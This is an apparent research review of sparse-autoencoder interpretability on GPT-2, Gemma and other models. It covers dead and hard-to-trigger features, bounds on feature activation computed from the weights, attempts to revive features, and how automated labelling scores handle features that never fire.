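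Makelov and colleagues found that common concepts can go missing too, which they call feature occlusion. In a prompt where John gives something to Mary, John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object. An attention head in layer 10 of GPT-2 helps copy the correct name to the output. The head's query, a vector that determines which earlier tokens the head attends to, contains information about both names. Removing the information about either name changes the model's preference between them by a similar amount.

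The autoencoders nevertheless often had a feature for nearly every one of the 216 names as an indirect object, but never for more than 22 of the names as a subject. (A feature counted if its firing matched the name with an F1 score above 0.5. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms.) A tester who wrote a prompt with John as the subject would probably get no response from the "John" feature, because it stands for John as the indirect object. There may be no feature for John as the subject.

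Makelov and colleagues still found few features for subjects when they used more data and more features. They trained on 100,000 prompts, more than the roughly 93,000 possible combinations of names and order, used up to 8,192 features, and varied the L1 penalty a hundredfold.

The researchers suspected that the stronger signal was hiding the weaker one. To measure the strength of each name in each role, they averaged the query vectors of all prompts with that name in that role and subtracted the overall average. These vectors were slightly longer for indirect objects than for subjects. When the researchers subtracted larger fractions of the indirect-object vectors from the queries and retrained the autoencoders, the autoencoders learned more features for subjects and fewer for indirect objects. Artificial data with the same difference in length produced a similar imbalance, so a difference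 in strength can be enough by itself to cause one.

This is direct evidence from GPT-2 small, but it comes from one attention head and from autoencoders trained on a single task. Bloom's autoencoders are trained on the residual stream, which carries information about many more things at once, so weak signals there have more competition. Nobody has measured how many concepts those autoencoders miss for this reason.

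## How can a dead feature be told from one that is hard to trigger?

Running more text can prove that a feature is live, but a feature that stays silent might still activate on text that hasn't been tried. To prove that it's dead, a researcher has to examine the autoencoder's weights and check whether any text could push the feature past its threshold.

### Trying more text

If a feature never fires on a corpus, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its firing rate. A larger corpus lowers that bound, but ten times as much text lowers it only tenfold. Testing a different kind of text, such as source code or the late parts of long documents, can be a better way to find inputs that trigger the feature.

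Testing each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens by itself also takes little compute. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, did this with Bloom's layer 8 autoencoder, placing each token after a start-of-text marker, and 76% of the features fired on at least one token. The other 24%, about 5,900 features, aren't dead, because by Bloom's count virtually every feature in this layer is live. Most of them probably need more context. A minority of layer 8 features also stayed silent on all of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm found the behaviour of these features more interesting and more related to meaning. So a feature that doesn't fire on any short input may be one of the more useful ones.

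### What the weights can prove

Any feature with a non-zero encoder direction fires on some vector. If w is the feature's row of W_enc and b is its bias in b_enc, the vector x = b_pre + tw gives the feature a pre-activation of t‖w‖² + b, which is positive once t is large enough. But GPT-2 may never produce such a vector from any text.

At layer 0, this question has an exact answer. The vector entering the first block is the sum of a token vector e and a position vector q, and the rest of the text has no influence on it. GPT-2 has 50,257 token vectors and 1,024 position vectors, and any token can occupy any position. The highest pre-activation the feature can reach is therefore

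max(w · e) + max(w · q) − w · b_pre + b

with each maximum taken over all the vectors of that kind. If the result is negative, the feature is dead in the strict sense. If it's positive, some text makes the feature fire, though that text may be nonsense. The calculation takes about 51,000 dot products per feature, so a laptop could check all 4,915 dead features in Bloom's layer 0 in under a minute. Nobody seems to have published the result.

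In deeper layers, attention mixes in earlier tokens, and there are far too many possible vectors to check. An upper bound can still settle some cases. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

w · (x − b_pre) + b ≤ ‖w‖ ‖x − b_pre‖ + b

A feature with encoder weights w and bias b can't fire on any activation within distance R of b_pre if ‖w‖R + b is below zero. R can be set to the largest distance from b_pre found in a big sample of activations. If ‖w‖ is 0.02, b is −2.4 and R is 100, the pre-activation can't exceed 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, so the feature is silent on the whole sample and on any other text whose activations stay within that distance.

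GPT-2's first token complicates this. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that the first token's vector is typically close to ten times as long as the others, and shows the difference in GPT-2 Medium. In the example, R would rise to about 1,000 and the bound to +17.6, which is too high to show that the feature is dead. The first position can be checked separately, because its vector depends only on its own token and so has just 50,257 possible values. R then has to cover only the later positions. Those may need checking too, since *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found extreme values in Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model, on delimiters and on words such as "and" as well as on the first token.

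The bound is also loose because it assumes that the longest vector points exactly along w. In 768 dimensions, the dot product of a randomly oriented vector with a fixed one is typically only about 1/28 of the product of their lengths. Many dead features will therefore fail the test, so failing it doesn't show that a feature is live.

Separating the constant shift from the varying signal, as Simon and colleagues do, gives a tighter bound. The shift, w · (μ − b_pre) + b, can be calculated exactly, so only the signal has to be bounded. This helps little if b_pre is close to the average μ, where Bloom's training initialized it.

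Treating the longest direction separately should help more. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounts for 97% of the variance in GPT-2's middle layer, because a few activations are enormous. Call that direction v, and let r be the largest distance from the average once the part along v has been removed. The feature is silent on the sample if

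w · (μ − b_pre) + b + max[(w · v)(v · (x − μ))] + ‖w_⊥‖ r < 0

where w_⊥ is the part of w at right angles to v. If the longest vectors are long mainly because of v, then r is much smaller than R.

OpenAI's autoencoders rescale every input to length 1, which limits how high a feature can score. The formula that Gao and colleagues give has no b_enc, so the highest possible score is ‖w‖ − w · b_pre. This is positive unless b_pre extends further than 1 along the feature's direction. Training starts b_pre at the geometric median of vectors of length 1, so initially it can't extend further than 1 in any direction. The bound is therefore unlikely to prove any of these features dead. A positive maximum doesn't prove that a feature is live either, because its score still has to rank among the top k.

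When no bound settles whether a feature is dead, it helps to record its highest pre-activation instead of its activation. A feature that peaked at −0.05 over ten million tokens is a better candidate for further testing than one of similar scale that never rose above −40.

### Encoder and decoder directions that still match

Some autoencoders start each feature with identical encoder and decoder directions. Training then makes the two directions diverge, but only if the feature gets a training signal. A feature whose directions still match has probably learned very little.

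Dooms and Wilhelm noticed this in autoencoders they had trained on GPT-2 small. These were TopK autoencoders with 12,288 features and an extra table that supplies a basic reconstruction for each token, so that the features don't have to. When they plotted the cosine similarity between each feature's two directions, a separate group of features appeared with a peak at 0.9. This group corresponded almost exactly to the features whose activation never exceeded 3. (Their text places the autoencoder at layer 5 and the caption at layer 8.)

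A feature that reaches an activation of 2 is live by the definition used here, but other checks also suggested that these features had learned nothing useful. Nearly all rarely ranked among the 30 highest-scoring features, and their activations were often hard to interpret. Nearly all also had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with the closest of Bloom's features. A random direction in 768 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.15 with the closest of 24,576 other random directions, so these features were hardly more similar to Bloom's than a random direction would be.

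High similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder directions is evidence of too little training, but a very rare feature might also have high similarity. Low similarity doesn't show that a feature is live, because any initial match could have disappeared without the feature ever firing. OpenAI's autoencoders started with matching directions, but AuxK trains dead features and can make their directions diverge. In Bloom's autoencoders, the faulty ghost gradients could change a dead feature's decoder direction without changing its encoder direction.

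### Reviving features from their output tokens

A dead feature has no activating examples, but its decoder direction still shows how it would affect the model's predictions. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) used these effects to look for inputs that would make dead features fire.

Two methods, VocabProj and TokenChange, label a feature from its effect on the output, so neither needs a text on which the feature fires. VocabProj normalises the feature's decoder direction and multiplies it by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into a score for each token. GPT-4o mini then writes a label from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. TokenChange runs 32 random passages through the model, forces the feature to a high activation, and lists the tokens whose scores change most on average.

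The revival experiment used Gemma-2 2B and 1,850 features that Neuronpedia listed as dead, based on a sample of about 25,000 passages of 128 tokens each. The features came from autoencoders for the residual stream and for the MLP, the step in each block that processes each token's vector separately after attention. For each feature, the language model Gemini wrote 150 sentences that fitted the feature's output-based labels. The researchers also built 1,450 sequences, each with a start-of-text marker followed by one to 32 tokens that the two methods had picked out, including tokens the feature makes less likely. They counted a feature as revived if it fired on any of these 1,600 inputs.

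In total, 576 features (31%) fired. The table shows which inputs made them fire. The figures marked "about" were calculated by subtraction, assuming each revived feature was counted once.

| Input | Number per feature | Features revived |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written sentences | 150 | 70 (12%) |
| Start marker and one token | about 400 | 423 (73%) |
| Start marker and 2 to 32 random tokens | 1,050 | about 83 (14%) |

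The success rate was much higher for the residual stream (62%, or 491 features) than for the MLP (9.1%, or 85 features). The 62% doesn't quite fit the description of the sample as equally split, because with 925 features of each type, 491 would be 53%.

The Gemma autoencoders use JumpReLU, which sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature, so these firings weren't just noise around zero. At least 576 of the features that had looked dead in Neuronpedia's sample were therefore live.

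### Would unrelated tokens have worked as well?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that researchers can use output-based labels to find inputs that a corpus misses. But they report no control in which they tried the same number of unrelated tokens, so it's unclear how much the labels helped.

The number of attempts alone can't explain the result. The random sequences contain roughly 9,000 tokens per feature, and the sentences might add another 2,000. A feature that was silent on 3.2 million tokens of web text probably fires on fewer than one token in a million. On 11,000 tokens of similar text, it would have about a 1% chance of firing, far below 31%.

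However, the test inputs weren't similar to web text. Most successes came from a single token right after the start marker. Each passage has only one such position, so Neuronpedia's 25,000 passages can have covered at most 25,000 of the about 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary there. An unusual token in this position might trigger some features regardless of their labels. In GPT-2, after all, most of Bloom's layer 8 features fire on some token in this position, though those features are live and Dooms and Wilhelm could try the whole vocabulary.

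The marker that opens every text is another possible confound. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes features that fire strongly on this marker, including a coffee feature that fired about as strongly on it as on text about coffee. If the revival test counted activations on the marker, a feature like this would have passed on every input. Running the marker alone would identify these cases.

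A better control would give each feature the inputs written for a different dead feature in the same layer. If 62% of the residual-stream features still fired, the labels would have contributed nothing.

Even a clear advantage for a feature's own tokens wouldn't prove that the feature had learned a concept. If a feature never trained, its encoder and decoder directions would still match. VocabProj picks tokens whose output vectors point along the decoder direction. GPT-2 uses the same vectors for reading tokens and for predicting them, so a token's vector in the residual stream will tend to point the same way. The matching encoder could then respond to the token, even if both directions were random. This might also help explain why so many more residual-stream features revived, since the residual stream carries the token's own vector and the MLP's output doesn't.

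The 70 features that fired on sentences are better candidates for real concepts. One of them, from layer 23, had an output-based label about gaming and gameplay. It fired on a readable line that was about player agency and branching narratives but didn't contain the word "game". When the researchers forced the feature to a high activation, the model wrote about game tutorials and game balance, so the input and output agree.

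The researchers also report that many revived features were easy to interpret and passed a test of their effect on the model's output, in which a language model had to pick out the texts written under the feature's influence from three sets. This tests only the decoder direction. A feature can push the model towards words about games without activating on texts about games.

### Searching for a prompt automatically

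Prompt optimisation changes a text token by token and keeps the changes that raise the feature's activation. It doesn't need a label. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses gradients to estimate which token swaps will help, tests a batch of them and keeps the best. BEAST extends the text with tokens to which the language model assigns high probability, without using gradients. EPO also rewards fluent text, because the other methods often produce gibberish.

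In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) compared GCG, EPO and BEAST with their own method, which starts with a search like BEAST's and then makes swaps like GCG's. They tested 486 features of Gemma 2 2B. Their method reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the features, EPO on 78.6% and BEAST on 84.0%.

All 486 features already had activating examples, so the researchers had a peak activation to aim for. Nobody has shown that the methods work on features without such examples. When a feature's activation is zero, the search has no gradient to follow, so for a dead feature the program would have to maximise the pre-activation instead.

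A failed search doesn't prove that a feature is dead either. GCG often gets stuck on a text that no single token swap improves. When Cardoso and colleagues repeated it from the same starting text, the median gap between the best and worst run was 20% of the feature's peak activation in the corpus. They compare a feature that responds to only one token to a needle in a haystack, because the search gets little guidance until it happens to try that token. For these features, testing every token in the vocabulary works better.

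A successful search shows that the feature is live, but not that it means anything. Three people, one of them an author, rated how clearly the optimised texts showed each feature's pattern. GCG's texts were nearly always clear when they activated the feature more strongly than any corpus example did, but they were clear much less often at lower activations. A dead feature has no corpus examples for comparison, so it's hard to say whether an activation of 4 on a string of nonsense is strong or weak. Finding a fluent text that activates the feature would help. *ContextBench* (2025) benchmarks this by having a program edit a text so that a chosen feature fires while the text still reads naturally.

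Computing time is a smaller problem. A run took about 80 seconds on one graphics processor. At that speed, testing the dead features in Bloom's layer 2, which has as many as layer 0, would take about four and a half days. It would probably take less, because GPT-2 is much smaller than Gemma.

### Missed inputs or failed training?

A feature may look dead because the corpus lacked the right inputs, or because training left it with directions that don't correspond to anything. Gur-Arieh and colleagues favour the first explanation for at least some of Gemma's features, and the gaming feature is their best evidence. The group of features that Dooms and Wilhelm found in GPT-2 fits the second. Both explanations can be right, since the studies used different models and dead features can have more than one cause.

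The most direct test of a revived feature is to write new texts similar to the one that activated it, as Tian and colleagues did for live features. A gaming feature should fire on most new passages about player choice, and on real articles about the subject. A feature that never learned anything might fire on one odd token after a start marker, but not when the same token appears in a normal sentence.

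A researcher can also set the feature's activation to zero on the texts where it fires and check whether the reconstruction error rises. The error should rise if the feature has learned something useful. If the feature's direction is close to random, removing it should make little difference or even reduce the error, because the live features already account for most of the input.

A second training run provides weaker evidence. If a run that starts from different random weights produces nearly the same feature, the feature is unlikely to be an accident. But Delisle and Tan found a close match in another run for only 47 to 63% of live features across five models, including GPT-2, so a missing match is weak evidence about any one feature.

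No one seems to have published a revival experiment on GPT-2. The obvious place to try one is Bloom's layers 1 to 3, which have about 12,400 dead features in total and no exact test like the one for layer 0. But output tokens are a poor guide to what makes GPT-2's features fire. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a language model write five sentences that fit each label and five unrelated ones. A label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the sentences that fit. The table shows the share of labels that passed for OpenAI's 32K autoencoders.

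| Label based on | Residual stream | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Activating examples | 44.4% | 39.7% |
| VocabProj | 23.7% | 6.3% |
| TokenChange | 25.4% | 6.1% |

Bloom's dead features could do even worse, because the ghost-gradient bug may have left them promoting tokens that have nothing to do with the inputs they would respond to. It would make more sense to start from the encoder, by running every token through GPT-2 and building longer texts from the tokens that bring a feature's pre-activation closest to zero.

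## What does silence do to automated labels and their scores?

If a feature never fired on the corpus, a labelling pipeline can leave its label blank or send its all-zero activations to a language model and publish the model's response. Neuronpedia has an example of each for Bloom's layer 2 autoencoder, in which one feature in five is dead.

### Labels for features without examples

Feature 55 has a density of 0.000% and no known activations. It still has a label, written by GPT-4 Turbo, which reads in part "neuron 4 does not activate for any tokens in the provided dataset". According to the label, the neuron may be faulty or the text may not have contained anything that activates it.

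The "4" probably comes from the prompt. Prompts of this type show the language model some worked examples, numbered as neurons, and then the new case. In a version that Gur-Arieh and colleagues published, the worked example is neuron 1 and the feature to be labelled is neuron 2. If the prompt had three worked examples, feature 55 would have been neuron 4.

Feature 198 in the same layer also has a density of 0.000%, but Neuronpedia lists no label for it. This is more useful than feature 55's label, because a program can detect that a label is missing and skip the feature. The program would treat feature 55's label like any other and might prompt a language model to write sentences that fit it.

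A density of 0.000% doesn't prove that a feature was silent. If Neuronpedia rounds to the nearest thousandth of a percent, a feature could fire up to 15 times in 3.1 million tokens and still show 0.000%. Feature 55's label is further evidence of silence, since GPT-4 Turbo apparently received only zeros.

Neuronpedia's page for feature 973 also carries the notice "No Known Activations", but this one is almost certainly wrong. The feature's density is 0.007%, or about 220 firings if it comes from a sample of the same size. Its three labels are all about the word "silent" or silence in general, and the tokens it promotes most include "silent", "silence" and "mute". A language model couldn't have produced these labels from a list of zeros. The most likely explanation is a fault in storing or displaying the examples, as with the "did not" feature in layer 7. Running the feature on a few sentences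 containing "silent" would show whether it fires.

### Averages that leave out silent features

Most pipelines avoid labels like feature 55's by requiring a minimum number of activating examples for each feature. The average score is then calculated only from the features that met this requirement.

The number of features that fail to meet this requirement depends heavily on the corpus. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through Gemma 2 9B and counted how often the features of two autoencoders fired. RedPajama-v2 and the Pile are both large text collections, and the Pile is closer to the autoencoders' training data.

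| Autoencoder | Text | Passage length | Never fired | Fired fewer than about 200 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 features | RedPajama-v2 | 256 tokens | 15% | 30% |
| 131,000 features | RedPajama-v2 | 1,024 tokens | 5% | not reported |
| 131,000 features | The Pile | 256 tokens | 1% | 15% |
| 16,000 features | RedPajama-v2 | 256 tokens | not reported | about 10% |

By the 10-million-token criterion, 15% of the larger autoencoder's features are dead on one corpus and 1% on the other. Yet the median detection scores were nearly the same, at 0.74 for labels based on RedPajama-v2 and 0.76 for labels based on the Pile. Random labels scored 0.51.

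The scores are so similar because a silent feature can't be included in the test. Paulo and colleagues scored each feature on 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 passages on which it didn't fire. A feature with fewer than 100 activating passages doesn't have enough for this test. Another of their tests forces a feature to a higher activation and scores a description of the effect on the model's output. For that test, they excluded features that fired on fewer than 200 of the 10 million tokens, or one token in 50,000, which is within the range Bloom considers healthy for GPT-2. EleutherAI's earlier tests on GPT-2 needed 50 activating passages per feature, so they couldn't include dead features either.

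These minimums are reasonable, since a label based on three examples would be little more than a guess. But they can make an autoencoder look better than it is. Suppose that 20% of its features are dead, as in Bloom's layer 2, and that the labels of the other 80% have an average score of 0.8. If the dead features count as zero, the average over the whole autoencoder is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.64

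A second autoencoder with no dead features and an average score of 0.75 would look worse than the first in a published comparison, even though a larger share of its features would have usable labels.

The right value for a missing score depends on why it is missing. If 80% of features have scores and those average 0.8, the overall average depends on how the other 20% are counted. If they are dead, they could be given 0.5, about what guessing scores in a detection test, which would bring the overall average to 0.74. If they are live but fire too rarely to score, their labels could score anywhere from 0 to 1, so the overall average could be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.84. A published average is much easier to interpret when it appears with the share of features excluded and the reason for excluding them.

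### Scores based on known activations

A simulation score is the correlation between the predicted activations, p, and the real ones, a:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

where ā and p̄ are the averages. If the feature is silent on the whole text, every a is zero, and so is ā. The formula becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A program must then drop the feature, give it a score of zero or return an error, and each choice leads to a different average.

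A correct prediction of silence gets no credit under correlation scoring. Feature 55's label implies an activation of zero on every token. If the feature is dead, that prediction is perfect, but it has no correlation score. The same problem affects live features when a program calculates a correlation for each passage and then averages them, because a feature may be silent on some passages.

Detection and fuzzing have a different problem. A dead feature provides only passages on which it doesn't fire, so a scoring model that always answered "no" would get them all right. Paulo and colleagues also describe two scores based on ranking, one of which measures how closely each passage resembles the label. Both scores estimate the probability that an activating passage ranks above a non-activating one, so they require passages of both kinds.

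All of these scores can be high for a live feature even if it usually stays silent on new texts written from its label. Paulo and colleagues point out that random non-activating passages are too varied to show whether a feature responds to a token everywhere or only in a particular context. The "did not" feature's broad negation label could therefore score well in detection, because every activating passage contains a negation and many random passages don't.

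### The input test on GPT-2

The input test that Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran on GPT-2 includes ten new sentences, five that match the label and five that are neutral. The test takes the feature's highest activation in each sentence, and the label passes if the average is higher for the matching five.

A feature that is silent on all ten sentences averages zero on both the matching and the neutral ones. The label fails because the matching average must be higher, just as it would if the feature had fired only on the neutral sentences. The test therefore counts total silence as a wrong label, whatever caused it. But one weak activation on a matching sentence can be enough for a label to pass. If that activation is 0.1 and the other nine sentences produce nothing, the averages are 0.02 and 0.

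For OpenAI's 32K GPT-2 autoencoders, the table compares labels based only on activating examples with labels that also use each feature's effect on GPT-2's output. In the second and third rows, the language model wrote one label from the examples and output tokens together. In the last row, the researchers joined three finished labels.

| Basis of the label | Residual stream | MLP |
|---|---|---|
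| Activating examples | 44.4% | 39.7% |
| Examples and VocabProj tokens | 59.6% | 51.2% |
| Examples, VocabProj and TokenChange tokens | 60.4% | 50.2% |
| Three finished labels joined together | 42.4% | 24.4% |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the GPT-2 results as noisier than those for larger models, but the differences here are large compared with the margins of error, which are 3 percentage points or less.

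The labels cause a good part of the failures. Every row covers the same features, so differences in sensitivity can't explain why the pass rate for the residual stream rose from 44.4% to 60.4%. At least 16% of the features must have failed with the first label and passed with the better one, so they could fire on short written sentences. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that longer labels may help simply by giving the sentence writer more chances to include a token that activates the feature, which would still be an effect of the label.

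Dead features probably account for very few of the failures, since the best guess is that well under 1% of the features in OpenAI's layer 8 autoencoders are dead. The remaining failures could come from labels that are still wrong, features that need more than one sentence of context, or features that respond unreliably.

The 44.4% pass rate is also a poor measure of how often the features fired. Assuming the failing features were silent on their matching sentences, between about 9% and 44% of all the matching sentences triggered their feature. The lower figure applies if every passing feature fired on only one of its five sentences, and the higher figure applies if every passing feature fired on all five.

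### Scores that require half the maximum

Other tests count each sentence separately and set a higher threshold. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write sentences from a label and counted a sentence as successful only if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum in the ten strongest corpus examples. They call the share of successful sentences generative accuracy.

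Suppose a feature's maximum is 20 and ten sentences give activations between 7 and 9.5. The feature fired every time, but its generative accuracy is zero. The same label would easily pass the input test if the neutral sentences produced no activation. The higher threshold for generative accuracy helps exclude weak activations, which can be noise, but a low score then doesn't show whether the feature fired weakly or not at all.

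The SAGE method uses these activations to improve the label. A language model proposes four explanations for a feature and writes a test sentence for each, then uses the feature's activation on that sentence to accept, reject or revise the explanation. For one feature of Qwen3-4B, the ordinary label was about negative contractions ending in "n't". The feature was silent on "won't" and "don't", so SAGE narrowed the label to "can't". A feature in Gemma 2 2B was labelled as being about locks in multithreaded code. It didn't respond to someone turning the lock on a door, and SAGE added this limit to the label.

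Han and colleagues compared SAGE's labels with ordinary labels from Neuronpedia's method on three models. GPT-5 wrote both sets. They also measured predictive accuracy, the correlation between simulated and real activations on corpus passages. The table shows the results for layer 23, the deepest they tested.

| Model | Generative accuracy, ordinary labels | Generative accuracy, SAGE | Predictive accuracy, ordinary labels | Predictive accuracy, SAGE |
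|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

For Qwen3-4B, the ordinary labels predicted activations on existing passages almost as well as SAGE's did, but only 9% of the sentences written from the ordinary labels activated the feature strongly. So even when a label's predictions correlate fairly well with activations, a sentence written from it may not activate the feature. This evidence is limited, because each figure in the table comes from ten features and none of the models is GPT-2.

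SAGE also rejects an explanation if repeated tests produce no meaningful activation. This is sensible when the explanation is wrong, but it could discard a correct explanation of an insensitive feature, because SAGE doesn't estimate sensitivity separately.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) uses the same half-maximum rule on a larger sample of 300 features per layer and takes the maximum from Neuronpedia's stored examples. It also reports the input test for the same features and labels. The table compares Neuronpedia's default labels with those written by the paper's own model, which learned to write labels that produce high activations.

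| Autoencoder | Default labels, half maximum | Default labels, input test | SAEExplainer labels, half maximum | SAEExplainer labels, input test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 21.0% | 62.7% | 46.1% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 33.9% | 49.0% | 58.4% | 68.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 16.2% | 38.3% | 26.6% | 51.0% |

The default labels for Gemma 2 9B have a success rate of either 21% or 63%, depending on the test. Weak firing may not explain the whole gap, because the input test also allows five attempts. If each sentence independently had a 21% chance of activating its feature strongly, at least one of five would succeed 69% of the time. We can't tell from the published averages how many of the unsuccessful sentences activated their feature weakly and how many didn't activate it at all.

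The half-maximum threshold also depends on how well the corpus covers the feature. For one Llama feature, the highest stored activation was 2.97, but a sentence about films with "Hates" in their titles reached 12.44. Using the new maximum would raise the threshold from about 1.5 to 6.2, so even the strongest corpus example would count as silent. A rare feature has fewer chances to activate strongly in the corpus, so its threshold will often be too low, which makes its label look better.

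One stage of SAEExplainer's training also excludes silent features. For each feature, the model proposes six labels, and another model writes four texts from each one. If none of these texts activates the feature to a set level, this stage skips the feature. Otherwise, the model learns to prefer the label whose texts produced the highest activation. This can favour narrow labels that name the strongest trigger. When the researchers increased the number of proposed labels, generative accuracy rose, but the labels became worse at describing the feature's effect on the model's output, which the researchers attribute to a narrower choice of meaning.

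### Is the label poor or the feature insensitive?

Feature 973 has one label about the word "silent" and another that also covers related concepts. A sentence written from the first label will contain "silent", while one written from the second might be "The crowd fell quiet". If the feature responds only to the word, it will fail to activate on more of the sentences written from the second label.

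To separate the two effects, let q be the probability that a text written from the label contains what the feature responds to. Let s be the feature's sensitivity, here the probability that it fires on a text that does contain it. If the feature fires on other texts with probability f, the expected success rate is

P = qs + (1 − q)f

For most features f is close to zero, so P is about q times s.

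A success rate of 0.5 could therefore mean that half of the texts are unsuitable and the feature fires on all the rest (q = 0.5, s = 1). It could also mean that every text is suitable and the feature fires on only half of them (q = 1, s = 0.5), or that both probabilities are about 0.71. Writing more texts from the same label makes the estimate of P more precise, but can't show which explanation is correct.

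Tian and colleagues' method estimates the missing number, s, by having a language model imitate the activating examples without seeing the label. If the imitations are good, the share of them that triggers the feature is an estimate of s, and dividing P by it gives q. The table shows three hypothetical features with the same success rate.

| Success rate from the label | Label-free estimate of s | Implied q | Main problem |
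|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.53 | The label |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.71 | Both |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | The feature |

Both measurements should use texts of similar length and the same activation threshold. Otherwise, a label might seem poor only because its texts gave the feature less context or had to reach half the feature's maximum activation. For a feature that fires often, f isn't negligible, but it can be estimated from the neutral sentences in an input test. Then q = (P − f)/(s − f).

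Ten texts of each kind aren't enough for a reliable answer. If a feature fires on five of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 24% to 76%. With 50 out of 100, it narrows to between 40% and 60%. The product of q and s also has to be calculated for each feature before averaging. If q and s are both 1 for one feature and both 0.2 for another, the average success rate is 0.52, but multiplying the average q by the average s gives 0.36.

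The label-free estimate of s can also be wrong. If some of the imitations miss the relevant trait, the estimate will be too low, and dividing by it will make the label look better than it is.

Comparing two labels for the same feature doesn't require an estimate of s. When f is near zero, s cancels out, so the ratio of the success rates equals the ratio of the q values. The higher success rate also gives a lower limit for s, since P can't be greater than s.

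Nobody seems to have published label-free estimates of sensitivity for the public GPT-2 autoencoders. The nearest figure is Huang and colleagues' average of 0.645 for "rare" features in their own GPT-2 autoencoders at k = 32. If OpenAI's features had the same average sensitivity and perfect labels, 64.5% would fire on at least one of their five sentences even in the worst case, where each feature either always fires or never does. If every feature had a sensitivity of exactly 0.645 and the sentences were independent, over 99% would. Only 44.4% of features in the residual stream passed, so insensitivity of this size wouldn't be enough to explain the failures. This agrees with the improvement from better labels, but Huang and colleagues' features fire much more often than OpenAI's typical ones, which could be less sensitive.

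### Why silence doesn't show that a concept is absent

Suppose a feature labelled "chess" stays silent on a text. How strongly this suggests that the text isn't about chess depends on the success rate P. If half of the texts in a collection are about chess and the feature never fires on the others, the probability that a silent text is about chess is

(1 − P) / (2 − P)

When a label's success rate is 0.95, a text has about a 5% probability of being about the labelled topic if the feature is silent, so silence is good evidence that the text is about something else. The probability rises to 33% at a success rate of 0.5. At 0.09, the rate for ordinary labels in Qwen3-4B's layer 23, it is 48%, so silence is almost no evidence either way.

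Some features also respond to a concept in a different place from where a reader would look for it. Paulo and colleagues describe a Gemma feature that fires where a word about reputation is likely to come next, and makes the model produce such words. If a sentence opens with "Reputation", there is no earlier text from which to predict the word, so the feature may well stay silent even though the sentence is about reputation.

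Concluding that the model itself doesn't represent the concept would be a bigger mistake. When absorption silenced the "starts with S" feature on "short", for example, Gemma 2 2B could still spell the word. A silent feature doesn't show whether GPT-2 represents a concept, so it is better to train a simple classifier to detect the concept from the model's activations.
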